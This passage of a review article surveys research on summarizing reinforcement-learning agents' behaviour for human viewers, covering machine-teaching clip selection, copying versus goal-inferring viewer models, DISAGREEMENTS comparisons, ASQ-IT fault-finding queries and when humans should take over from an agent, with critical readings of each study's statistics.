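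People taught with the best forgiving model scored higher than those taught with the perfect-reasoner model (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues had picked the forgiving model as the best of five using the same data, which biases the comparison in its favour. There was almost no correlation between the number of clips people saw and their scores (r = 0.03). People taught with the best model also scored higher than those shown eight clips of random traffic, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

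People who had seen only one of two opposite strategies were worse at predicting the other than people who had seen neither. For example, those who had only watched the car merge in front tended to think it always would. Huang and colleagues counted the clips of each strategy a group had seen, using a negative count if the group had seen only the opposite strategy. This count correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83).

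Huang and colleagues then changed the algorithm to add clips of any missing strategy once further clips would teach the modelled viewer little. In a follow-up with 53 people, this combination beat random traffic (p = 0.049), whereas one random clip of each strategy did not (p = 0.159). Neither result is strong. The p-value of 0.049 isn't corrected for multiple comparisons, as they acknowledge. They also report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of covering both strategies, but their F statistic of 1.82 corresponds to about 0.18. I would still take the harm from one-sided clips seriously because the correlation behind it is so large.

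### What each clip tells a viewer who infers a goal

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives a simpler example of which differences between clips matter to such a viewer. A delivery robot is penalised for each step it takes and, three times as heavily, for crossing a patch of mud. In one clip it takes a two-step detour round the mud, so the penalty for crossing must be at least that of two steps. In another, the detour would take four extra steps and the robot goes straight through, so the penalty is at most that of four steps.

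The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let w be the weights in the robot's reward, μ the total of each feature along the robot's path, and μ′ the totals along some other path the viewer has in mind. If the robot chose the best path, then

w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0.

In the first clip, the robot's path has one fewer patch of mud and two more steps than the direct route, so the condition becomes −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. With w(step) = −1, this gives w(mud) ≤ −2. Each clip rules out some weights, and the remaining weights form the clip's "behaviour equivalence class", the set of rewards for which the behaviour shown is the best. A perfect reasoner learns more from a clip when this set is smaller.

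Suppose a viewer starts by thinking that the penalty for mud could be anywhere from 0 to 10 steps. The table continues the example with invented clips, shown one after another.

| Clip | What the robot does | Possible cost of one patch, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mud | Goes straight | 0 to 10 |
| One patch, two-step detour | Goes round | 2 to 10 |
| The same clip again | Goes round | 2 to 10 |
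| One patch elsewhere on the map, two-step detour | Goes round | 2 to 10 |
| One patch, four-step detour | Crosses | 2 to 4 |
| The same clip again | Crosses | 2 to 4 |
| Three patches in a row, eight-step detour | Goes round | 2.67 to 4 |
| Three patches in a row, ten-step detour | Crosses | 2.67 to 3.33 |

Repeating a clip adds nothing, and neither does moving the mud elsewhere on the map, even though that clip looks new. Only clips in which the trade-off changes are useful. The last two rows narrow the range further, but only for a viewer who counts the patches and the steps.

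The example also suggests why a one-sided summary can be worse than none. If the viewer starts out thinking all costs from 0 to 10 are equally likely, they give a 60% chance that the robot would take a four-step detour. Seeing only the two-step detour raises this to 75%, yet the robot would cross the mud. So a truthful clip of one situation can make even a viewer who reasons perfectly more wrong about another. Some of the harm that Huang and colleagues found may come from this, as well as from people assuming that the car always does the same thing.

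The method assumes that the robot acts optimally for its own reward. If its sensors miss the mud, it will drive through even when the detour is very short, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that its reward has no penalty for mud. The method also recovers only the ratios between reward weights, since doubling every weight leaves the behaviour unchanged. A viewer could learn these ratios exactly and still not know how often the robot delivers the package.

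### People who demonstrate on purpose

Human teachers seem to look for informative variation without being told to. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to somebody else.

Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching someone the concept "even numbers". Drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}, but a learner shown the first set would probably think the concept was "the number 2". A good teacher picks examples that rule out the alternatives. In their model, the probability that a teacher demonstrates path j to convey reward R is proportional to P(R | j)^α, where P(R | j) is how strongly an observer would infer R from the path and α is how hard the teacher tries to be clear.

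In one experiment, 58 people moved across a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty, and the participants knew which. Half earned money for doing the task. The other half also earned money according to how well a partner would do on a new grid after watching them.

The people who were showing visited a more even mixture of coloured tiles (an entropy of 0.50, against 0.39). They also returned more often to tiles they had already visited (1.38 times on average, against 0.10), often looping between safe colours to show that they were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from their paths. Ho and colleagues report testing no other learner, so the study is better evidence of how people teach than of how people learn from varied examples.

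A policy summary can't fully copy this technique. If the agent never loops, a clip of it looping would misrepresent it. The summary's author can only choose situations where the agent's ordinary behaviour happens to be informative.

### Viewers who copy

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, questioned whether viewers infer a goal at all. Someone might just find the most similar situation in the summary and expect the same action. The equivalent in machine learning is imitation learning. Lage and colleagues state the selection problem in a form that covers both kinds of viewer:

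choose T, with |T| = k, to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here T is a set of k states with the agent's actions, M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy this viewer would reconstruct from T, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Changing M can change which summary is best. In the mud example, a goal-inferring viewer learns nothing from a second two-step detour elsewhere on the map, but a copying viewer gets another scene to match against. A copying viewer needs clips that cover the different ways a situation can look, and may be confused by two similar scenes in which the robot does opposite things.

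Lage and colleagues simulated both viewers. Their copying viewer predicts the agent's action in a new state from the actions in the summary, giving more weight to those from similar states. The algorithm builds this viewer's summary by repeatedly adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in other states. For the goal-inferring viewer, the algorithm looks for a small set of runs that identifies the reward. They tested both methods on a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent switches two drugs on or off according to six blood measurements. With few exceptions, each simulated viewer did best with the summary made for it.

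Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people. Each person saw one type of summary for either the grid or the HIV task and predicted nine further actions. The researchers had picked summaries and questions for which the match made a large difference with simulated viewers. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated copying viewer | Simulated goal-inferring viewer | People | Guessing |
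|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV treatment | Inferring a goal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grid | Copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Grid | Inferring a goal | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying when asked how they had made their predictions, and only one person described inferring a goal. The summary made for copying raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.45 (p < 0.001). It showed 12 separate states, while the other summary showed runs of three consecutive states. Consecutive blood tests probably look alike, so the summary made for copying may also have been more varied, which is much the same advantage for a viewer who copies.

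On the grid, the type of summary made no difference. There, 27% of people described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal (20 people) were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying (11 people). The groups were small, and the direction of cause is unclear because people who had spotted the pattern would have had a goal to describe.

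People did far worse than the simulated viewers with matching summaries, partly because they paid attention to different things. Some thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre, although they had been told that it responded only to colour. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. An algorithm built on the assumption that viewers look at colour cannot predict their mistakes about position.

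*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* explicitly states the underlying assumption that the teacher knows how the learner learns. It looks for the demonstration that takes the least effort while still leading the learner to the right policy. The assumption is reasonable when the learner is a program, but with people it may not hold even for one person throughout a session. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) classified participants' volunteered comments and found that a few people seemed to switch between the two ways of reasoning.

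The number of clips may matter too. In one of their studies, where people saw two or three clips per task, 32% of the classified comments resembled inferring a goal and 27% resembled copying. In the other, where people saw five clips, the figures were 68% and 12%. Lee and colleagues caution that their tutorials told people which features carried rewards, and this may have encouraged them to think about goals. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar, which would fit both sets of results.

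*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) includes a way to score summaries using a model that imitates the policy directly. A summary scores well if the model can predict the agent's actions in states it hasn't seen. The paper presents the match between this model and human readers as a hypothesis.

### Order, difficulty and small differences

A perfect reasoner could learn everything from a few very informative clips, in any order. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would do better with gentler teaching. They used three small grid tasks, including a version of the mud example with 25,600 possible demonstrations. For each clip, they measured how large a range of rewards remained possible after seeing it. The smaller the range, the more informative the clip was, and the harder they expected it to be to understand.

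The first study showed 54 people two or three clips per task, with low, medium or maximum information, then asked them to find the best path in new layouts. They succeeded 67%, 65% and 61% of the time respectively. The differences were not significant, and the trend was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People also rated the most informative clips as the least informative. With only two or three such clips, there is little margin for a viewer to misunderstand one, and real viewers may need to see the same point twice.

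The second study had 108 people and five clips per task. One group saw clips ordered from easy to hard, another saw the same clips in reverse, and a third saw only hard clips. The order made almost no difference to the results. The hard-only group did better on the hardest tests than the easy-to-hard group (46% against 34%, p = 0.05), and tended to do slightly worse on the others. Participants thus did best on tests that resembled their clips, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that some of them were copying.

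The study tested ordering clips by difficulty. Every clip showed the robot acting optimally, so it didn't test whether an early failure affects how people judge later successes. First impressions could easily matter more in that case than they did in this study.

Lee and colleagues also varied how the clips looked. Half the participants saw successive clips that were as similar and uncluttered as possible. For example, the robot and its package might stay where they were while one new patch of mud appeared, so that a change in the robot's route had one visible cause. The other half saw dissimilar, cluttered clips. On the hardest tests, participants who saw the similar, uncluttered clips succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the others (p < 0.001). The two groups did not differ on easier tests.

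That result helps decide how much variation to show, because it separates the behaviour in the clips from their surroundings. A viewer may cope well with different behaviour if little else changes. In the all-types Frogger summary, almost everything could change from one clip to the next. But Lee and colleagues' comparison combined similarity with lack of clutter, so either could have produced the benefit. The people who did better also reported more effort and puzzlement, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to vague wording in the questions.

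### Choosing each clip against what the viewer now believes

The 2021 method measured every clip as if the viewer knew nothing, so a repeat counted for as much as the first showing. In 2022, Lee and colleagues instead kept track of what the viewer should have learned so far. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws several rewards that the viewer might still believe in.
2. For every possible clip, it works out what the viewer would expect the robot to do under each of those rewards.
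3. It compares these expectations with what the robot really does, and picks the clip that would rule out the most.
4. It updates the viewer's supposed beliefs and starts again.

After seeing the two-step detour, for instance, many viewers would expect the robot to make a four-step detour as well. The clip in which it drives through the mud contradicts that expectation, so the method shows it next. The earlier method compared the robot's path only with paths that began with one different action. Such a path might avoid the mud and then turn back into it, which no sensible viewer would expect.

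They also tried introducing features gradually. For example, the first clips would concern only mud and steps, the next only battery charging and steps, and the last all three. The study had 216 participants in four groups, and each participant saw five to seven clips in each of three tasks. The table gives the share of tests on which participants predicted the best path.

| How clips were chosen | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
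|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | No | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Earlier method | Yes | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| From the viewer's beliefs | No | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| From the viewer's beliefs | Yes | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Neither technique had a significant effect overall. Belief-based selection improved results on hard tests (0.44 against 0.37, p = 0.048) but lowered them on easy ones (0.83 against 0.90, p = 0.002), and people found that it took more effort. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.18).

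The table suggests that belief-based selection and gradual introduction may work better together. The entire loss on easy tests came from the group that saw belief-based clips without the gradual introduction. Clips chosen to contradict a viewer's expectations may skip the basics unless they are introduced gradually. However, this evidence comes from one group of about 54 people. In two of the three tasks, Lee and colleagues also chose slightly less informative clips for that group, to keep the number of clips equal.

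A newer method treats the viewer's beliefs as a full probability distribution. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in a short paper in a workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They score the value of showing action a in state s as

P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, Rᵢ),

where R* is the agent's true reward and the Rᵢ are samples from what the viewer currently believes. Suppose the robot crosses the mud with probability 0.9 and the viewer's beliefs put this at 0.3 on average. The score is then 3. Once the viewer also expects 0.9, it falls to 1, so the method has a built-in reason to move on to something else. The algorithm plans a whole sequence of steps with a high total score.

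Huang and colleagues' approach requires the true reward to be on a fixed list of candidates. Choudhury and colleagues instead allow a continuous range. They report better estimates of the reward in simulation, including on a small grid with three goals, but leave tests with people and comparisons with other machine-teaching methods to future work. Someone also has to specify the viewer's initial beliefs. Lee and colleagues assumed only that people expect robots to avoid unnecessary steps, which is a safe assumption but gives little information about any particular viewer.

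### Testing the viewer between clips

An algorithm can also ask the viewer questions and use the answers to correct its guesses about what they have learned. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) took this approach in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, partly because of the poor results on easy tests in 2022. They suspected that people had been shown new material before they had grasped the early points.

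Their system teaches in short lessons, such as one on the upper and lower limits of the robot's penalty for mud. After the clips, the viewer predicts the robot's path in a layout that looks different from those just shown. If the prediction is wrong, the system shows the correct path and another clip on the same point, then keeps testing the viewer until they answer correctly.

The system keeps a large set of beliefs the viewer might hold, each with a weight. After showing a clip, it leaves the weights of beliefs consistent with the clip unchanged and lowers the others, with larger reductions for beliefs that fit less well. Because it lowers weights gradually, it can recover when a wrong answer shows that the viewer didn't learn what a clip was meant to teach, which a model that deleted every inconsistent belief could not do.

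Lee and colleagues report that this teaching reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is how much less reward a predicted path would earn than the robot's best path, so a near miss counts for less than a bad mistake. The corrective clips repeat a lesson that a perfect reasoner would already have learned, so for real viewers it may be better to use some clips for repetition than to show a new kind of situation. However, this turns the summary into a course, which takes more of the viewer's time and can't be made in advance as a single video for everyone.

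Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, added mistakes to this kind of teaching. Narayan noticed that people's understanding of complicated policies seemed to stop improving at some point, and suggested this might be partly because they only saw the robot behave optimally. In maths lessons, pupils who explain and correct a wrong solution tend to remember the material better. Narayan's participants likewise saw a robot take a wrong path and corrected it to match the real policy.

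Narayan's findings suggest that seeing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning aloud help people retain a policy. People who reasoned about the robot's goals also predicted its actions best. Incorrect demonstrations add a contrast that recordings of an optimal robot can't, because the robot never made those moves. Unless they are clearly marked as wrong, viewers will mistake them for the robot's real failures and underestimate it.

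## Selecting clips for the decision the user faces

Machine teaching aims to let viewers predict whatever the agent does, but most users need less than that because they have one decision to make. The right amount and kind of variation depend on that decision. Someone choosing between two self-driving cars learns little from clips in which both cars would do the same thing. Someone supervising one car needs to see where it drives worse than they would. A developer looking for the cause of a fault may want to see nearly the same scene repeatedly, with one thing changed each time.

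### Choosing between two agents

Users who compare two agents by watching a separate summary of each can miss how the agents differ. HIGHLIGHTS picks high-stakes moments, such as the last jump onto a lilypad in Frogger, and decent agents often do the same thing in those moments. Suppose, for illustration, that two agents act alike in the 50 most important of 1,000 states and differently in 300 of the others. Two five-clip summaries would then show no difference. If the summaries do show different scenes, with one agent on the road and the other on the river, viewers don't learn how either would have handled the other's situation.

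Amitai and Amir, in *I Don't Think So*, deal with both problems by making one summary for the pair. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. One agent, the "Leader", plays the game. At each state, the algorithm checks which action the other agent, the "Disagreer", would take.
2. If the two actions differ, the Disagreer carries on alone from that state for a few steps while the algorithm records what happens.
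3. The algorithm resets the game to the state where they disagreed, and the Leader plays on until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, the algorithm pairs each of the Disagreer's branches with what the Leader did from the same state, and scores the pair.
5. It keeps the five highest-scoring pairs, leaving out those that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state as another.
6. The agents swap roles and the process starts again, because the Leader's choices determine which situations come up.

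Each clip shows both agents on the same screen, moving together and then separating. In Frogger, the clips lasted ten steps and the branches five. In a driving simulator, both were twice as long.

The score is the difference in value between the states where the branches end:

|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L is the Leader's last state, s_D is the Disagreer's, and V(s) adds up the two agents' own estimates of how good state s is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table applies this to three invented disagreements between cars.

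| Disagreement | V at the end of the Leader's branch | V at the end of the Disagreer's branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Disagreer gets stuck behind a lorry | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The cars overtake on different sides and end up level | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 |
| The Leader keeps its distance, the Disagreer speeds up, and each prefers its own result | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0 |

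The score favours cases where both agents' estimates show that one of them ended up worse off. It rightly leaves out the overtaking, but also the third case, which a buyer choosing between a cautious car and a fast one would want to see.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) separates these two kinds of difference. It attributes a disagreement to preference if both agents strongly favour their own action, rate the starting state about equally, and give their own results similar ratings. If one agent rates its own result much lower than the other does, the paper attributes the disagreement to ability. In the third row, each agent rates its own result at 0.9, so the last condition for preference holds.

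The first condition is harder to apply. Gajcin and colleagues use a softmax to measure how strongly an agent favours an action. The softmax turns Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and they suggest a threshold of at least 0.8. Their driving agent has five actions, so if its Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible share is about 0.40 and no state could pass. The threshold therefore works only with unscaled Q-values, and which states pass then depends on the size of the rewards.

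### What the comparison studies found

In their first study, Amitai and Amir asked 74 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the better of two Frogger agents. The expert agent averaged about 110,000 points, an agent with poor vision 55,000, and a half-trained agent 50,000. One group saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent and the other saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries.

The DISAGREEMENTS group chose correctly more often for all three pairs. The advantage was very clear for both pairs that included the expert (p < 0.001) and smaller for the pair of weaker agents (p = 0.018). The weaker agents' average scores were nearly equal and came from only ten games, so the "correct" answer for that pair is uncertain. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS often thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog hopped between logs. The groups were about equally confident, so here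 too confidence did not match accuracy.

DISAGREEMENTS had another advantage in this study. Participants in its group saw two summaries of each pair of agents, one with each agent as Leader. Both agents appeared in every clip, so participants saw each agent in ten clips instead of five, always alongside the other agent. Some of the benefit may have come from this additional exposure and direct comparison rather than from the choice of moments.

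The second study tested whether people could tell how agents differ when neither is better overall. Forty-five people compared driving agents that Amitai and Amir had rewarded for different things: speed and a clear lane ahead, distance from all nearby cars, or speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Everyone saw both kinds of summary and said which agent showed more of a given trait.

DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair (p = 0.014), but mainly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Its clips showed the clear-lane agent with no cars in its lane, so the agent drove fast and looked careless about distance. Most people found the two methods equally useful. There is much stronger evidence that DISAGREEMENTS helps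 users find the more skilful agent than that it conveys what each agent prefers, as one would expect from its score.

There has been little other work on this. Saulières lists only two papers under policy comparison.

### Whether showing only differences exaggerates them

A DISAGREEMENTS summary shows only states where two agents act differently, and favours those where the difference has the largest consequences. Even if the agents differ in just 20 of 1,000 states, they will differ in every clip, so viewers who take the clips as typical will think the agents are much less alike than they are. This matters little to someone who only wants the better agent, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether that agent is worth twice the price.

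The summary can also favour the wrong agent. Suppose the agents disagree 100 times. Agent A comes out ahead by 2 points in 95 cases, and agent B by 30 points in the other five. If these gains can be added together, A is better by 190 − 150 = 40 points overall. But the five largest gaps all favour B, so a summary that shows only those five disagreements has B ahead in every clip.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, provide some evidence on how often this happens. Their participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system offered a new policy, chosen from a small set of ready-made ones because it best matched the corrections. This did not always improve the agent. Participants watched the old and new policies side by side, then accepted or rejected the update. The 280 people whose data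 the researchers kept were in four groups:

- One group saw both policies on the board they had just given feedback on.
- One saw them on a random board.
- One saw them on the board where their scores differed most.
- A control group saw no comparison and automatically received every update.

People who saw the board with the largest difference were best at judging which policy was better on average over 18 boards. They did better than the random-board group (p < 0.0001), who also watched the policies side by side, so here the benefit came from the choice of board. When an update made the agent worse, the largest-difference group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the agent, so accepting an update was usually right, and many people who saw no striking counterexample seem to have accepted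 the update.

The familiar board was better for the narrower question of how an update affected that board. When updates were improvements, people who had seen the familiar board answered this correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who had seen the largest difference. Those who had seen the familiar board were also more likely to say that the clips showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

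So extreme differences led people to the right conclusion more often than not, at least among a handful of policies on simple boards. We can't tell from the study whether people overestimated the size of the differences, because nobody had to estimate it. At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. One reassuring sign is that, in the largest-difference group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such gap.

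### Deciding when to step in

A user who supervises an agent has to compare it with themselves. Menkes, Hallak and Amir model this choice in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. At any step, the person can take over from the agent for h steps, at a cost c. In symbols, taking over in state s is worthwhile if

H(s) − c > A(s),

where A(s) is the expected total reward if the agent continues and H(s) is the expected total if the person acts for the next h steps.

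Suppose c is 20. In the left-hand lane, the agent would earn 40 and the person 70, so the person should take over. In the middle lane, the agent would earn 65 and the person 70, so the person should leave the agent in control even though they are the better driver. The person usually has a fair idea of H(s) and c but doesn't know A(s), which the summary is supposed to help them estimate.

Which clips are useful depends on the decision the user faces. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that pointlessly changes lanes on an empty road. It may do so often, and a summary meant to reproduce the whole policy would have to include it. But the lane changes affect neither safety nor journey time, so showing them wouldn't help a user decide whether to take over.

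They propose three ways to score a candidate summary. All three train models on the summary alone and test them on recordings that the models haven't seen:

- Score 1 trains several networks to estimate the agent's Q-values and measures how much their estimates vary. It divides this by the variation among networks trained on all the recordings. Lower is better.
- Score 2 takes the average estimate from each set of networks and squares the difference between the two averages. Lower is again better.
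- Score 3 trains a model to copy the agent's actions and takes the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the agent really did. Giving the right action a probability of 0.8 contributes −0.22, and giving it 0.1 contributes −2.30. Higher is better.

Checking every possible summary would take too long, since even 100 recorded runs can be combined into about 75 million sets of five. The search instead starts with random sets. In each round, it keeps some of the best sets, mixes runs from pairs of good sets, and adds new random sets.

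None of the three scores includes the cost c, the length h or the person's own ability. A nervous beginner and an expert driver would therefore get the same summary of the same car, although they should take over in different places. Score 3 also gives every recorded state equal weight, so the harmless lane changes on an empty road count as much as equally frequent mistakes in traffic. Menkes and colleagues identified this weakness in earlier methods.

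In a pilot study, people watched a summary and then tried to identify the same agent among others. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of how the agents changed lanes or how fast they drove. A single crash in a varied summary can therefore distract viewers from the rest of the agent's behaviour. Participants also found summaries of seven runs too long, and the main study used five.

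The main study had 160 participants and tested only Score 3. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Participants watched a summary with either a high or a low score, then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five of the pairs had a right answer. The group with the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and more often identified the left lane as the problem.

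This is weak support for the score. A low-scoring summary may be worse than a random one, and the study had no random or HIGHLIGHTS group to compare it with. People also had to choose one scene from each pair, so their answers couldn't show whether they would take over far too often. Huang and colleagues' Pong study could measure this because it asked about each scene separately.

### Finding a fault by asking for clips

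A developer with a suspicion about an agent needs clips that test it, and no algorithm can choose these without knowing what the suspicion is. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) therefore lets users request clips themselves. In the driving version, the user fills in menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 different requests.

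Someone who knows the task must first write rules that label every recorded frame with simple facts such as "lane 1" or "behind a car". The system translates each request into temporal logic, a notation for what is true next, always or eventually. It scans the labels forward to a frame where a matching stretch ends, then scans backwards to find its start. The user sees up to four randomly chosen matches and can load more.

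People without training in logic could understand these requests. Amitai and colleagues gave 40 laypeople six multiple-choice questions on matching requests to clips or descriptions, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding what had to happen in the middle of a clip. But recognising the right request among four options is much easier than thinking of a useful one.

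A second study tested that harder skill with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Everyone watched two clips and guessed the trigger. Eight people then checked their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five used a fixed set of 40 clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which they could rewatch. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly right one earned 1. A first guess could also earn 2 points if it listed several triggers, including the exact one.

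| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answers | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exact | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

These groups are very small, and if the tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap in exact answers at least this large, in this direction, about a third of the time. How people used the clips is more informative. Three of the five people with the fixed selection had the right trigger among their first guesses, then gave it up for a vaguer one. One of the five complained of a "lack of variance", which made guesses hard to refute, and a "lack of consistency", which made them hard to confirm.

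Those complaints are consistent for someone testing an idea. To confirm that lane 2 with a car below is the trigger, you need many clips that share that combination and differ in everything else. To rule out lane 2 alone, you need clips in lane 2 without the car. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV varies its clips by general similarity, so it includes either kind only by chance.

### What users asked and what they missed

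Many of the requests were sensible. One participant asked for clips of the car above another in lane 2, to reproduce the fault, and then for clips of it above another car in any lane, to see whether the lane mattered. They also tested lane 2 alone as an explanation and quickly rejected it. Another participant began with the idea that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and reached the exact answer after nine requests and 72 clips.

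Others stopped too early. Amitai and colleagues describe one participant who grew more confident although the answer was only partly right, which they attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In an earlier exercise, the participant who later reproduced the fault methodically chose one trigger from a list after seeing it work in 12 clips, and never tested the last option. The answer was right, but 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trigger that worked only 78% of the time would still produce a run of 12 about one time in 20.

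A more serious problem is that a request can specify the very outcome the user wants to test. The same participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether the car could get there or would crash on the way. The experimenter explained that the system shows only clips that match the request, so no failed attempt could appear. One of the paper's examples has the same flaw. To judge how well a frog crosses the road, a user might ask for clips that start before the road and end before the river. If the frog survives 60 of 100 attempts, this request returns only the 60 successes, and the user sees no failures. To estimate how often the agent succeeds, a user should specify only how the clip begins.

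Users also wanted options that the menus lacked. Laypeople wanted to specify speed and the distance and positions of other cars, and they were curious about rare events such as emergency vehicles and obstacles on the road. Students wanted to exclude certain situations and compare the results of two requests side by side. Even a menu with more options could only find what is in the recordings, so it wouldn't show how the agent handles an emergency vehicle if the agent has never met one.

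### User control against a fixed selection

A fixed summary suits someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. It takes a few minutes to watch and needs no training, whereas laypeople spent about ten minutes on a tutorial before they could use ASQ-IT. Amitai and colleagues accept that their tool may be an unnecessary burden for someone who only wants a general impression. They also found it hard to get paid online participants to explore an agent, because these participants want to finish quickly, as ordinary users may too.

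Giving users control makes the most sense when they have a specific question and can recognise the answer. It also makes them responsible for how varied the clips are, so someone who asks only about lane 2 will learn nothing about the other lanes. A system can help by suggesting clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a tool for people who train an agent by saying which behaviour they prefer. Ten experts used it and were told to follow its suggestions two-thirds of the time. They made errors in 10.8% of their judgements, compared with 12.8% when they judged ready-made pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

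Amitai and colleagues would like users to start with HIGHLIGHTS for an overall impression and then request clips of whatever looks odd, but they haven't tested this combination. It should work well for faults that show up in high-stakes moments. However, HIGHLIGHTS users in the fault-finding study complained that the clips often showed the seconds before a crash but not the event that triggered it. A user who starts from such clips would know that something was wrong but would have to guess which clips to request next.

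## Adding text, frequencies and explanations to the clips

Varied clips are hard to interpret largely because viewers don't know how much weight to give each one. A caption or a number might help them decide. Several such additions help people answer questions about an agent, but few studies have tested whether they correct misjudgements of its competence.

### Labels for frequency, reason and performance

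A caption could give the frequency of a situation, as Amir and Amir recommended, with wording such as "Situations like this make up 10% of play." It could also give the reason for choosing the clip. Viewers of the all-types Frogger summary would then have known that one of its six moments was rare. An overall figure, such as the agent's average score, could correct what people infer from the clips about the agent's skill.

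In principle, frequencies could remove much of the conflict between showing variety and giving a fair impression. Take the invented agent that succeeds in 99% of routine situations and 60% of hard ones, where hard situations make up 10% of what it meets. Suppose a viewer sees ten clips and estimates the agent's overall success rate:

| Ten clips | Does the viewer know the proportions? | Average error, in points | Standard error, in points |
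|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | No | 0 | 6.8 |
| Five routine, five hard | No | −15.6 | 11.2 |
| Five routine, five hard | Yes | 0 | 4.6 |

A viewer who knows the proportions can give the routine clips 90% of the weight and the hard clips 10%. The resulting estimate is right on average and varies less than an estimate based on random clips. The viewer also sees five hard situations, whereas ten random clips contain only one on average. But this works only if the clips of each kind are a random sample and the viewer does the weighting. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips aren't a random sample, so labels alone wouldn't fully correct the impression the clips give.

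The experiments by Amir and Amir, Huber and colleagues, and Sequeira and Gervasio did not compare the same clips with and without a frequency label. Huang and colleagues' Pong study came closest to testing performance figures, but the group that read the policy's success rate saw no clips, so the study compared the figure with the clips instead of combining them. People also can't tell from a success rate where the failures happen, which may be why that group tended to take control more often.

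### Having a language model describe the policy

Admoni and colleagues replace the clips with a written summary. Their system, SySLLM, works as follows:

1. The agent plays a number of games, and the system records them.
2. Hand-written rules put each step into words. One line might state that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and the next that it moves forward.
3. The system combines these lines with the rewards, a description of the game and instructions for the language model. The instructions ask for recurring patterns, inconsistencies and figures such as success rates.
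4. If the record is too long for the model, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.
5. The model writes ten versions of the final summary. A second model converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system ranks the versions by their distance from the average list. It keeps the fifth closest.

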